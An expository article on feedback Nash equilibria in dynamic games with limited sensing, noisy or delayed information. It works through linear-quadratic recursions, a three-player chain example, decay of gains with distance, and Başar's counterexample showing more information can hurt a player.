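# Feedback Nash equilibria when players cannot see or share the full state

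## Dynamic games and what the players know

In a dynamic game, several players act over time steps, their actions change a common state, and each player's cost depends on that state. Economists use such games to study resource extraction, pricing and pollution control, and engineers use them for vehicles and robots that share a space. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player chooses its action based on the current state of the whole system, including the other players' states. Real players seldom see the full state, because sensors miss things, readings contain errors, and messages arrive late or not at all.

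In *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) simulate three robots trying to keep a formation while moving in a plane. Robot 1 follows a wavy reference path. Robots 2 and 3 each try to hold a set position relative to the other two robots, so that the three form a triangle 4 metres wide and 2 metres high. Each robot's own state consists of four numbers, its position and velocity in two directions, and the robot controls its acceleration. Its objective penalizes its squared distance from where it should be and its squared acceleration.

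Robot 1 can plan alone because its cost does not depend on the other robots. But robot 2's best position depends on where robots 1 and 3 are going, and where robot 3 goes depends on robot 2. Because robots 2 and 3 depend on each other, the problem is a game rather than three separate control problems.

### The game in symbols

Take $N$ players and $T$ decision times; $T$ is the horizon. Write $x_i(t)$ for player $i$'s own state at time $t$, $x(t)$ for all players' states stacked together (twelve numbers in the formation), and $u_i(t)$ for player $i$'s control, which is its action. The dynamics are

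$$x(t+1)=f_t\big(x(t),u_1(t),\dots,u_N(t)\big),\qquad t=1,\dots,T,$$

and player $i$ wants to make its own cost small:

$$J_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t}\big(x(t),u_1(t),\dots,u_N(t)\big)+g_{i,T+1}\big(x(T+1)\big).$$

*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this model. Other models add a random disturbance to the dynamics, and the players then minimise expected cost. The state, together with future actions and disturbances, must determine everything that happens next. A robot's state therefore includes its velocity, because two robots at the same spot with different velocities end up in different places.

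The game is linear-quadratic (LQ) if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic:

$$x(t+1)=A_t\,x(t)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}B_{j,t}\,u_j(t),$$

$$J_i=\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(x(t)^\top Q_{i,t}\,x(t)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}u_j(t)^\top R_{ij,t}\,u_j(t)\Big)+\frac12\,x(T+1)^\top Q_{i,T+1}\,x(T+1).$$

Here $A_t$ describes how the state changes if no player acts, and $B_{j,t}$ describes how player $j$'s control affects it. In player $i$'s cost, $Q_{i,t}$ weights deviations of the state and $R_{ij,t}$ weights player $j$'s control. Usually $Q_{i,t}$ is assumed to be positive semidefinite, so that no deviation contributes a negative cost, and $R_{ii,t}$ positive definite, so that any nonzero control by player $i$ adds to its own cost. With Gaussian noise and measurements added, the game is an LQG game.

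Many definitions also allow terms linear in the state and the controls. Hungerländer (2008) points out in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* that such terms let each player have target values, since a cost like $(x-\tilde x)^\top Q(x-\tilde x)$ penalises distance from a desired state $\tilde x$. The formation, with its reference path and triangle, is an LQ game in this wider sense.

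LQ games are the standard case mainly because they can be solved. If the other players' controls stay fixed, each player faces a convex problem, so the first-order conditions for an optimum are sufficient as well as necessary. Fridovich-Keil, in the monograph *Smooth Game Theory* (2024), derives the equilibrium from matrix recursions both for players who see the state throughout and for players who see it only at the start. LQ games also help solve harder games. When players see only the initial state, each iteration of Newton's method on a general game's optimality conditions is nearly the same computation as solving an LQ game, except that it also uses second derivatives of the dynamics. With a single player, the steps still make progress if those derivatives are omitted. Fridovich-Keil knows of no such result for several players, so the justification for omitting them is partly empirical.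 Liu and colleagues use similar repeated LQ approximations for robots that must cross paths without colliding.

### Actions, strategies and the Nash condition

An action is what a player does at one moment, and a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the player might know at that moment. Fridovich-Keil shows the difference with a one-step game in which player 1 picks top or bottom and player 2 picks left or right. If player 2 must choose without seeing player 1's choice, its two strategies are the same as its two actions. If it sees player 1's choice first, it has four strategies: always left, always right, left after top and right after bottom, or the reverse. Both versions have the same actions and costs, but in the second, player 2 can react to player 1's choice.

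Let $\eta_i(t)$ be what player $i$ knows at time $t$. Its strategy $\gamma_i$ sets $u_i(t)=\gamma_{i,t}(\eta_i(t))$, and $\Gamma_i$ is the set of strategies open to it. With $\gamma_{-i}$ for the other players' strategies, the strategies $\gamma_1^*,\dots,\gamma_N^*$ form a Nash equilibrium if

$$J_i(\gamma_i^*,\gamma_{-i}^*)\le J_i(\gamma_i,\gamma_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \gamma_i\in\Gamma_i .$$

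The condition holds the other players' strategies fixed, not their actions. If robot 2 drifts out of line and robot 3 can see it, robot 3 will steer differently, and robot 2 must account for that response when it works out whether drifting lowers its cost. The condition also compares only strategies in $\Gamma_i$, so a robot that cannot see robot 3 cannot deviate to a strategy that uses robot 3's position. Changing what the players can see may therefore change the equilibria even if the dynamics and costs stay the same.

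A feedback Nash equilibrium is more demanding because the inequality has to hold from every time and state onwards, including states the players would never reach if they all kept to their strategies.

### Information structures

The information structure of a game specifies what each player knows each time it acts, or "who knows what about the system and when" (*Decentralized stochastic control*, 2013). A single controller with known, noise-free dynamics hardly needs one, because it can compute the whole trajectory in advance, so a fixed plan does as well as a rule that depends on the state. In *More Information is Not Always Better*, Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025) stress that dynamic games require an information structure because other players' reactions depend on what those players see.

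Hungerländer, adapting definitions from Başar and Olsder's textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, gives each player $i$ a measurement $y_i(t)=h_{i,t}(x(t))$ and information $\eta_i(t)$. The information is some subset of all players' measurements up to time $t$ and all players' controls before $t$. The function $h_{i,t}$ describes the sensor, and the choice of subset describes memory and communication. The table lists the main cases, where $v_i(t)$ is measurement noise and $d$ is a delay in steps. In every case the player also knows the time.

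| Information structure | What player $i$'s strategy may take as its argument at time $t$ | Robot 2 in the formation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | $x(1)$ | Where all three robots started, and how fast |
| Feedback | $x(t)$ | All three robots' positions and velocities now |
| Closed-loop with memory | $x(1),\dots,x(t)$ | The same, now and at every earlier step |
| Observation of some players only | $x_i(t)$, and $x_j(t)$ for the players $j$ that $i$ observes at $t$ | Its own state and robot 1's, but not robot 3's |
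| Private noisy measurements | $y_i(1),\dots,y_i(t)$ with $y_i(s)=h_{i,s}(x(s),v_i(s))$, and its own past controls | Its own log of imperfect readings |
| Delayed sharing | Its own measurements up to $t$ and controls up to $t-1$; the other players' measurements and controls up to $t-d$ | Its own log up to now, and the other robots' logs up to $d$ steps ago |

An open-loop player knows the full initial state, including the other players' states, and then commits to a sequence of actions.

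The distinction between feedback and closed-loop strategies with memory matters a great deal for the equilibria of a noise-free game, even though past states add nothing to a forecast once the current state is known. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, recalls a 1974 counterexample with two players, two stages and a state that is a single number. One player acts at both stages and at the second may use both the initial state and the current one. The game has uncountably many Nash equilibria, linear and nonlinear. On the equilibrium path, this player can compute the current state from the initial one, so many different rules give the same action there, but each gives a different response if the opponent deviates. Adding a little random noise to the dynamics removes this redundancy and leaves one equilibrium, whose strategies use only the current state.

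Janani S K and colleagues call the case where players observe only some of the other players interleaved. In their example, player 1 observes player 2, player 2 observes player 3, and player 3 observes player 1, so player 1's strategy is a function of $x_1(t)$ and $x_2(t)$. The set of observed players may change from step to step, as when a driver loses sight of a car that passes behind a building.

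Two players with the same sensor can have different information if only one of them keeps its old readings. *Output Feedback Guaranteed Cost Equilibrium in Networked Multi-Agent Linear-Quadratic Difference Games* (2026) restricts each player's action to a fixed matrix times its current reading, $u_i(t)=F_i\,y_i(t)$. *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) lets a strategy use the player's whole measurement history. Both are forms of output feedback, in which a player acts on its measurements rather than the state.

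Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues analyse one-step delayed sharing in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012), where all players know every measurement and control up to the previous step and only the newest measurement is private. They call the shared part common information. A longer delay $d$ keeps more information private, which increases the asymmetry between the players (*An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, 2023). *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) adds variants in which the players exchange their full histories only every few steps, or share their controls but not their measurements.

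Başar describes the theory of Nash equilibria as almost complete when all players see the full state or all use open-loop strategies, but he calls the problem "extremely challenging" when players have only local states or measurements. Even in an LQ game, the equilibrium strategies may have no finite-dimensional description, because each player has to guess what the others know.

### Missing, noisy and late information

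A player may be missing part of the state because its sensor does not measure it, because the sensor measures it with error, or because another player has the measurement and the link between them fails or is slow. Much writing on multi-robot systems groups these cases together as limited sensing and communication, although they call for different remedies.

Suppose robot 2's camera gives exact positions but no velocities. Its observation is $y_2(t)=C_2\,x(t)$, where the matrix $C_2$ picks out some of the twelve numbers in $x(t)$. Robot 2 can work out velocities by remembering successive positions, but memory does not help with a robot that never comes into view and never affects anything in view.

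With noise, robot 2 gets a reading of everything it needs, but each reading is off by a random amount $v_2(t)$, so $y_2(t)=x(t)+v_2(t)$. It can combine readings over time to reduce the error, but not eliminate it. In one set of simulations, Liu and colleagues let each robot know its own state exactly and see the others' states with Gaussian errors. Players can also have the same information despite noise. In *A system-level approach to generalized feedback Nash equilibrium seeking* (2025), all players receive the same public signal, a noisy and partial measurement of the state.

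Robot 3 knows its own position exactly, but over a slow link robot 2 receives that position some steps late. To work out where robot 3 is now, robot 2 must work out what robot 3 has done in the meantime, so it needs robot 3's strategy as well as the dynamics.

Delays also vary. *Optimal Two Player LQR State Feedback With Varying Delay* (2014) treats two controllers that never discard what they have received, so what counts is the effective delay,

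$$e(t)=\min\{d(t),\,d(t-1)+1,\,d(t-2)+2,\dots\}.$$

If the link had a delay of one step at the last time step and has a delay of four now, the effective delay is two, because the message that arrived last time is still in memory and is now two steps old.

Not knowing the state is also different from not knowing what the other players want. Robot 2 might be unsure whether robot 3 cares more about the triangle or about saving energy. Game theorists call this incomplete information, and Janani S K and colleagues treat it as a separate line of research, in which players try to learn one another's unknown costs or dynamics. Work on hidden states normally assumes that the players already know these. Nayyar and colleagues, for example, take the dynamics, the measurement model, the noise statistics, the information structure and all the cost functions as common knowledge. Robot 2 then knows exactly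 what robot 3 is trying to do but may not know where it is. The problem of feedback Nash equilibria under limited sensing likewise assumes that the players know the game but cannot see all of the state.

### A three-player chain

The formation game needs a computer. A smaller game keeps the same pattern of one player following another and is simple enough for hand calculation. Three players stand on a line at positions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Player 1 steers to zero, player 2 follows player 1, and player 3 follows player 2. Each moves only itself:

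$$x_i^{+}=x_i+u_i,\qquad i=1,2,3,$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is the position at the next time step. At the final step the costs are

$$J_1=\tfrac12(x_1^{+})^2+\tfrac12u_1^2,$$

$$J_2=\tfrac12(x_2^{+}-x_1^{+})^2+\tfrac12u_2^2,$$

$$J_3=\tfrac12(x_3^{+}-x_2^{+})^2+\tfrac12u_3^2 .$$

This is an LQ game. The matrix $A$ is the identity, each control enters only its own player's position, and player 2's weight on the next state, for instance, is

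$$Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the players start at positions 4, 1 and 0, player 1 moves by $-2$, and player 3 stays where it is. If player 2 moves up by 1, it joins player 1 at position 2 and incurs a cost of ½ for the move, while player 3 is two units behind player 2 and incurs a cost of 2. If player 2 stays where it is, it incurs a cost of ½ for the remaining gap to player 1, and player 3's cost is also ½. Player 2 is therefore indifferent between the two choices, but player 3's cost is four times as high if player 2 moves.

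Under the feedback information structure, player 3 sees all three positions before it moves. If it observes only the player it follows, it sees $x_2$ and its own position $x_3$, but not $x_1$. Its feedback Nash strategy still depends on $x_1$ because player 2 is about to move in response to player 1, even though $x_1$ appears in neither player 3's cost nor the equation for its position.

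## Why a feedback Nash strategy depends on every player's state

Finding how strongly player 3 in the chain responds to $x_1$ means solving the game, which requires stating the equilibrium condition exactly. The method goes back to Starr and Ho, who in 1969 studied Nash equilibria of continuous-time games in which the players' costs need not sum to zero.

### The condition at every time and state

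Write $J_{i,t}(x;\gamma)$ for the cost that player $i$ incurs from time $t$ to the end if the state at $t$ is $x$ and the players use the strategies $\gamma$. Strategies of the form $u_i(t)=\gamma^*_{i,t}(x(t))$ are a feedback Nash equilibrium if

$$J_{i,t}(x;\gamma_i^*,\gamma_{-i}^*)\le J_{i,t}(x;\gamma_i,\gamma_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every } i,\ \text{every } t,\ \text{every } x\ \text{and every feedback strategy } \gamma_i .$$

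Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) use the term "strong time consistency" for the requirement that this condition hold for every $t$ and $x$ (*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*). Open-loop equilibria do not always meet this requirement.

With a finite horizon, it is enough to check that no player gains by changing its action at one time and then returning to its equilibrium strategy. Liu and colleagues use this form of the condition. The game can therefore be solved backwards from the last decision time $T$, where each state defines a one-step game. Solving that game for every state gives each player's action and its cost-to-go $V_{i,T}(x)$, which is its cost from that time on as a function of the state. At time $T-1$ the players face another one-step game, with $V_{i,T}$ representing player $i$'s future cost, and so on back to the start.

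In Janani S K and colleagues' formulation of player $i$'s problem at time $t$, player $i$ takes the other players' actions at that time as given. But from $t+1$ onwards, their actions must satisfy $u_j(s)=\gamma^*_{j,s}(x(s))$, so player $i$ can influence them by changing the state they will see. The open-loop problem has no such constraints, and player $i$ takes all of the others' present and future actions as given.

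### The recursion for linear-quadratic games

In an LQ game the cost-to-go is quadratic at every stage. Suppose that at time $t+1$ it is $\frac12x^\top Z_{i,t+1}x$, where $Z_{i,t+1}$ is called player $i$'s value matrix. This is true after the last decision, with $Z_{i,T+1}=Q_{i,T+1}$. (Linear terms in the costs, such as target positions, only add a constant to each strategy, and the derivation leaves them out.) Dropping the time index on the matrices that describe the game, player $i$ chooses $u_i$ to minimise

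$$\tfrac12x^\top Q_ix+\tfrac12\sum_{j}u_j^\top R_{ij}u_j+\tfrac12\,x(t+1)^\top Z_{i,t+1}\,x(t+1),\qquad x(t+1)=Ax+\sum_jB_ju_j .$$

The problem is convex in $u_i$, so the minimum is where the derivative vanishes:

$$R_{ii}u_i+B_i^\top Z_{i,t+1}\Big(Ax+\sum_{j}B_ju_j\Big)=0 .$$

There is one such condition per player, and each contains the other players' actions as well as the player's own. All of them must hold together, for every $x$. Try linear strategies $u_j=-P_jx$. The state then cancels, which leaves

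$$\big(R_{ii}+B_i^\top Z_{i,t+1}B_i\big)P_i+\sum_{j\ne i}B_i^\top Z_{i,t+1}B_j\,P_j=B_i^\top Z_{i,t+1}A .$$

Stacking these equations for all players gives one linear system, $SP=Y$. Block $(i,j)$ of $S$ is $B_i^\top Z_{i,t+1}B_j$, plus $R_{ii}$ if $i=j$, and block $i$ of $Y$ is $B_i^\top Z_{i,t+1}A$. The solution $P$ contains the players' gains. In the three-robot formation, $P$ has six rows, one for each acceleration, and twelve columns, one for each state variable. It divides into nine blocks, and block $(2,3)$ gives robot 2's response to robot 3's position and velocity.

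If $S$ is invertible at every stage, the feedback Nash equilibrium is unique. Liu and colleagues assume invertibility, and it held in all their experiments, but the convexity of each player's own problem does not guarantee it. For example, if two players on a line each want to be at twice the other's position, with the same effort cost as in the chain, then $S$ has rows $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$ and is not invertible. The two players' optimality conditions contradict each other unless $x_1+x_2=0$, in which case infinitely many pairs of actions satisfy both.

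Substituting the strategies into the costs gives the value matrices one step earlier:

$$Z_{i,t}=Q_i+\sum_jP_j^\top R_{ij}P_j+F^\top Z_{i,t+1}F,\qquad F=A-\sum_jB_jP_j .$$

The matrix $F$ takes the current state to the next one when everyone plays the equilibrium. The equations for the value matrices, together with $SP=Y$, are the coupled Riccati equations. They reduce to the ordinary LQ Riccati equation when there is only one player. In a game with several players, they must be solved together, because each value matrix depends on all players' gains through $F$, and each gain depends on all players' value matrices through $S$ and $Y$.

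### Solving the chain

At the last step of the chain, $A$ is the identity, every effort weight is 1, and the value matrices are the weights on the final positions. The system is therefore

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\-1&2&0\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\-1&1&0\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Because $S$ is triangular, the players can be solved for in order. Player 1 minimises $\frac12(x_1+u_1)^2+\frac12u_1^2$ and goes half the way to zero. Player 2 goes half the way to where player 1 will be, and player 3 half the way to where player 2 will be. Written out in terms of the current positions, the strategies are

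$$u_1=-\tfrac12x_1,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac14x_1,\qquad u_3=-\tfrac12x_3+\tfrac14x_2+\tfrac18x_1 .$$

Players at positions 4, 1 and 0 move by $-2$, ½ and ¾, respectively. Player 3's move of ¾ is the sum of ½ from player 1's position and ¼ from player 2's.

Neither $S$ nor $Y$ has an entry linking player 3 to player 1. The link appears when $S$ is inverted:

$$S^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0&0\\\tfrac14&\tfrac12&0\\\tfrac18&\tfrac14&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

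The matrix $S$ equals $2I-N$, where $N$ has ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $S^{-1}=\frac12I+\frac14N+\frac18N^2$. The term in $N$ contains direct reactions, such as player 3's to player 2. The term in $N^2$ contains reactions to reactions, and its only nonzero entry links player 3 to player 1. A game with sparse costs and dynamics can therefore have a full matrix of gains.

If the game has an earlier step with the same costs, $S$ itself starts to fill in. Player 3's cost-to-go at the start of the last step is

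$$V_{3,T}(x)=\tfrac12(x_3-x_2)^2+\big(\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac18x_1\big)^2 ,$$

which contains $x_1$. One step before the end, player 3 therefore cares where player 1 goes, because player 2 will go after it in the step that follows. The third row of $S$ is now $(-\frac18,-\frac54,\frac52)$, with no zeros, and solving the new system gives

$$u_1=-0.6x_1,\qquad u_2=-0.6x_2+0.2x_1,\qquad u_3=-0.6x_3+0.2x_2+0.12x_1 .$$

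### When the dependence disappears

The argument does not need a line of players or quadratic costs. It has three premises:

1. Player $i$'s best action depends on what some player $j$ does.
2. Player $j$'s action depends on what it sees, including the state of some player $k$.
3. Player $i$'s strategy must be right from every state, so it cannot replace $x_k$ with a number computed beforehand.

Player $i$'s strategy therefore generally depends on $x_k$, even if $x_k$ appears in neither player $i$'s cost nor the equation for its motion. This dependence can disappear if several such effects cancel exactly.

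Player 1 in the chain does not satisfy the opening premise, because its cost and motion involve no other player. Its row of $S$ therefore has a single nonzero entry, and its strategy uses only $x_1$. If this is true of every player, $S$ and $Y$ are block-diagonal, so $P$ is too, and the game splits into separate control problems. Separate costs alone are not enough to split the game. For example, if two fishing fleets each care only about their own profit but fish the same stock, each fleet's catch still affects what the other can earn.

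More generally, suppose we draw an arrow from each player to every other player whose state or action enters its cost or its motion. In an LQ game with a unique equilibrium, a player's strategy can depend only on its own state and the states of players it can reach by following arrows. Player 2 in the chain cannot reach player 3, so its strategy ignores $x_3$. In the formation, robots 2 and 3 can reach each other and robot 1, so each of them needs all three states, while robot 1 needs only its own. When every player can reach every other, each player's strategy normally uses everyone's state.

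Player 3's dependence on $x_1$ also goes away if player 2 does not react to $x_1$. Suppose player 2 moves by ½ whatever happens. Player 3's best action is then $\frac12(x_2+\frac12-x_3)$, which does not include $x_1$. $x_1$ also drops out if player 2's strategy uses only $x_2$, because player 3 needs $x_1$ only to predict player 2's action.

If player 3's strategy did not have to be right from every state, player 3 would need much less information. From the starting states 4, 1 and 0, it could move by ¾ without observing any state.

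### Computing the path instead of observing it

In a noise-free game with a known initial state, players can follow the equilibrium path without sensing anything. Each player can solve the game in advance, compute where everyone will be at each step, and write down its own actions, so observations made along the path add no information. Observation matters once something has moved the state off the path, and it also matters for what each player expects to happen if it deviates.

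Suppose the players expected to be at 4, 1 and 0 before the last step, but a gust has pushed player 1 to 8. Player 2 sees this and moves by 1½ instead of ½. Player 3's feedback strategy makes it move by 1¼ instead of the planned ¾, at a cost of 1.56. If it kept to the plan, it would finish 1¾ behind player 2, at a cost of 1.81. Players 2 and 3 were where the plan put them before this step, so player 3 could not have detected the disturbance from $x_2$ and $x_3$ alone.

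Such disturbances leave the gains in a linear-quadratic (LQ) game unchanged if they are independent over time, have mean zero and simply add to the state, because they then add only a constant to each player's cost-to-go. Di (2021), in *First-Order Algorithms for Unconstrained/Constrained Dynamic Games and Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems*, compares plans and feedback in a game that is not linear-quadratic, in which two players fish a common stock. When the players applied their open-loop plans to a noisy version of the fishery, the stock drifted from its planned course. An approximate feedback strategy kept the stock closer to that course, but the fishing effort became erratic.

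Deviations matter even in a deterministic game. Li and colleagues give an example in which player 1 wants player 2 to be at the origin, while player 2 wants to catch player 1. The open-loop and feedback equilibria produce clearly different paths. A two-step version on a line can be solved by hand. After each step, player 1's cost is $\frac12x_2^2$ and player 2's is $\frac12(x_2-x_1)^2$, and each player's cost also includes half the square of its own move. Both players start at 14.

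In the open-loop equilibrium, neither player moves. Player 2 has already caught player 1, and player 1 cannot change player 2's plan, so moving would be wasted effort. In the feedback equilibrium, player 2 closes half of the remaining gap in the last step, wherever player 1 is, so player 1 can lead it towards the origin. Player 1 moves to 9 and stays there, while player 2 moves to 11 and then to 10.

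Both players can compute this path in advance, and neither learns anything by watching the other follow it. But if player 2 fixed its two moves, $-3$ and $-1$, in advance and stopped observing, player 1 would do better by staying at 14, since player 2 would end at 10 regardless. The path is an equilibrium path only because player 2 would notice if player 1 stayed at 14 and would respond. Players who also remember past states can support additional equilibria with such responses.

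In the chain, by contrast, players follow the same path whether they plan in advance or observe the state as they go, as long as nothing disturbs that path. *Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games on Directed Chain Networks* (Feng, Fouque and Ichiba, 2020) studies the chain in continuous time and finds that its open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide. No player in a chain can influence the players it cares about, so it gains nothing by trying to change how others act. The two equilibria differ when players are also attracted to the average position of a finite group, because each player then moves the average to which the others respond.

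### Whether the dependence fades with distance

Sparse interactions alone do not mean that a player can ignore those many links away in the interaction graph. The responses ½, ¼ and ⅛ in the last step halve at every link because of the particular costs. Suppose instead that each follower aims for $c$ times the position of the player ahead. In the last step, its response to a player $d$ places ahead is then $\frac12(c/2)^d$. With $c=1$ the response halves at every link, with $c=2$ it stays at ½ however long the chain, and with $c=3$ it grows.

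The length of the horizon matters too. The table extends the chain to more players and more steps, and lists how strongly a player responds to its own position and to the positions of those ahead of it. The fourth row adds a cost of $\frac12x_i^2$ for every player after each step, which draws each player to zero as well as to the player ahead. The last row gives the long-horizon gains that Feng and colleagues derive in continuous time. The pattern of these gains is comparable with the other rows, but their sizes are not.

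| Situation | Own position | One ahead | Two ahead | Three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| One step before the last | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Long horizon | 0.618 | 0.171 | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| Long horizon, everyone also drawn to zero | 0.732 | 0.077 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Long horizon in continuous time | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

When more steps remain, a player responds less to the nearest player, but the response falls more slowly with distance. Over a long horizon, the response to a player ten places ahead is about 0.009, compared with 0.0005 in the last step. Reactions have time to pass down the chain, so a player far ahead affects those behind through everyone in between.

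The long-run rate can be found exactly. Apart from the sign, the response to a player $k$ places ahead is the coefficient of $z^k$ in

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{(1-z)(5-z)}-(1-z)\Big),$$

and in continuous time it is the coefficient of $z^k$ in $\sqrt{1-z}$. The factor $\sqrt{1-z}$ makes the coefficients in both cases shrink like $k^{-3/2}$, so doubling the distance divides the response by only about 2.8. With the extra pull to zero, the square root becomes $\sqrt{(2-z)(6-z)}$ and the coefficients shrink at least as fast as $2^{-k}$.

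Cirant and Redaelli (2024), in *Some remarks on Linear-quadratic closed-loop games with many players*, prove that this difference between the plain and the anchored chain is part of a wider pattern. They study feedback equilibria of continuous-time LQ games with very many or infinitely many players, where each player's cost depends mainly on nearby players. Every equilibrium strategy still uses the whole state. If the horizon is short enough, the gains decrease with distance at least as fast as a bound derived from the costs, and adding players does not shorten the permitted horizon. When each cost involves only a few neighbours, this bound can decay exponentially with distance.

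For horizons of any length, they need stronger assumptions. Influence must run in one direction, as in the chain, and the costs must satisfy a condition they call strong gathering, which can hold, for instance, when each player is drawn to a common position as well as to its neighbours. The gains in the game with infinitely many players then decay exponentially. The plain chain narrowly fails this condition, and they obtain the $k^{-3/2}$ rate for it.

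A later theorem covers general graphs, but for players with less information. Cirant and Redaelli (2026), in *On the unimportance of distant players in sparse stochastic differential network games*, prove it for open-loop strategies and for strategies that use only a player's own state. Suppose we keep the players within $r$ links of a given player and assign arbitrary trajectories to the rest. The resulting error in that player's equilibrium path shrinks exponentially in $r$, whatever the length of the horizon, as long as each player's own state matters enough in its cost relative to its neighbours' states. In one example the players form a ring, and each penalises the distance between $x_i$ and $\mu x_j$ for both neighbours $j$. With quadratic penalties the theorem applies for every $\mu$ between 0 and 1. A $\mu$ below 1 pulls the states towards zero, because each player aims closer to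 zero than its neighbours are. The theorem does not cover $\mu=1$, where each player simply follows its neighbours.

The 2026 theorem does not automatically extend to feedback strategies, because feedback players also consider how others will respond to them. The two papers leave open whether feedback gains decay exponentially on an arbitrary sparse graph over a long horizon.

Other work measures the effect of distance through correlations. *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs* (Lacker and Soret, 2020) analyses LQ games in which each player interacts directly only with its neighbours. The equilibrium strategies depend on every player, but the correlation between two players' states decays with the distance between them. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves that correlations between equilibrium actions decay exponentially when the random influences on different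 players are independent. These results are weaker evidence that a player can ignore distant states, because a correlation describes how two players usually move together under ordinary noise, not how one would respond if the other were suddenly in an unexpected state, which is what a gain describes.

The gains are therefore a better guide to which players' states a player can ignore. *Short-time existence and uniqueness for some infinite-dimensional Nash systems* (2024) similarly treats a small derivative of player $i$'s cost-to-go with respect to $x_j$ as a sign that player $j$ has little effect on player $i$'s best strategy, and proposes removing such players from the game to obtain approximate equilibria. This works only in sparse graphs. If every player is linked to every other, as when they all follow the group's average, no player is far from any other. Each gain may be tiny in a large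 group, but the other players together still determine how the average moves.

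## Whether more information helps a player

Free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone, because that person can always ignore it. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of strategies available with less information and $\Gamma'$ the set available with more. Every strategy in $\Gamma$ is also in $\Gamma'$, so the lowest cost over $\Gamma'$ is no higher than the lowest cost over $\Gamma$.

In a game, the same argument works for player $i$ only if the other players' strategies $\gamma_{-i}$ stay the same, and they usually do not. The others know what player $i$ can see, so they can work out how it will react, and they choose strategies accordingly. Player $i$ can privately ignore what it sees, but this does not change what the others expect.

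In the earlier two-step game, where player 1 leads player 2 towards the origin, seeing the state makes player 2 worse off. In the open-loop equilibrium, both stay at 14, and the costs are 196 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. In the feedback equilibrium, they are 123 and 7.5. Player 1's second move is zero whatever it sees, so the costs differ only because player 2 sees the state before its own second move. If player 2 secretly decided not to look, player 1 would still move to 9, and player 2's lowest possible cost would still be 7.5. Player 2's cost returns to 0 only if player 1 knows beforehand that player 2 will not look.

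### Başar's counterexample

Memory can have a similar effect. The 1974 counterexample mentioned earlier comes from Başar's *A Counterexample in Linear-Quadratic Games* (1974). In this game subscripts on $x$ stand for times, not players. Player 1 chooses $u_0$ and then $u_1$, player 2 chooses $v$ once at the start, and the state is a single number:

$$x_1=x_0+u_0+v,\qquad x_2=x_1+u_1 .$$

$$L_1=x_2^2+u_0^2+u_1^2,\qquad L_2=x_2^2+v^2 .$$

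Both players want the final state to be near zero, and the only effort included in each player's cost is its own. The general version adds $\beta u_1^2$ to player 2's cost, but here $\beta=0$. When player 1 chooses $u_1$, it sees $x_1$ and remembers $x_0$.

Let $\hat x_1$ be the intermediate state that both players expect, given $x_0$, and suppose player 1's second move follows the rule

$$u_1=-\tfrac12x_1+p\,(x_1^2-\hat x_1^2).$$

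If $x_1=\hat x_1$, the second term is zero and player 1 moves by $-\frac12x_1$, which minimises its remaining cost. The number $p$ only affects what player 1 does after a surprise. Player 1's best first move is $u_0=-\frac12\hat x_1$. Player 2 knows the rule, so it knows that raising $v$ by a small amount raises $x_2$ by $\frac12+2p\hat x_1$ times that amount. Its optimality condition is therefore

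$$v=-\tfrac12\hat x_1\big(\tfrac12+2p\hat x_1\big)=-\tfrac14\hat x_1-p\,\hat x_1^2 .$$

Substituting both moves into the equation for $x_1$ gives

$$p\,\hat x_1^2+\tfrac74\hat x_1=x_0 .$$

Different values of $p$ give different equilibria. With $p=0$, $\hat x_1$ is $\frac47x_0$ and the costs are $\frac{12}{49}x_0^2$ for player 1 and $\frac{5}{49}x_0^2$ for player 2. With $p=1$ and $x_0=1$, $\hat x_1$ is about 0.454. Compared with $p=0$ at the same starting state, player 1's cost falls from about 0.245 to 0.154, and player 2's rises from about 0.102 to 0.153. (Başar's 2026 slides give a lower cost for player 1 because the formula there omits $u_0^2$.) For negative starting states the quadratic equation may have no real solution, so Başar limits $p$ according to the range of starting states.

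What matters to player 2 is the slope of player 1's rule at the expected state, that is, how much $u_1$ changes if $x_1$ is slightly different from $\hat x_1$. A straight-line rule with slope $s$ gives $\hat x_1=2x_0/(4+s)$, and the costs are

$$L_1=\frac{3\,x_0^2}{(4+s)^2},\qquad L_2=\frac{1+(1+s)^2}{(4+s)^2}\,x_0^2 .$$

Every slope other than $-4$ gives a linear equilibrium. The table lists some of them for $x_0=1$, with Başar's curved rule for comparison.

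| Player 1's second move | Slope $s$ | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offsets any surprise in $x_1$ | −1 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Best move for whatever state occurs ($p=0$) | −½ | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| Ignores $x_1$, as in an open-loop plan | 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| Başar's rule with $p=1$ | 0.41 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Makes any surprise eleven times larger | 10 | 0.015 | 0.622 |

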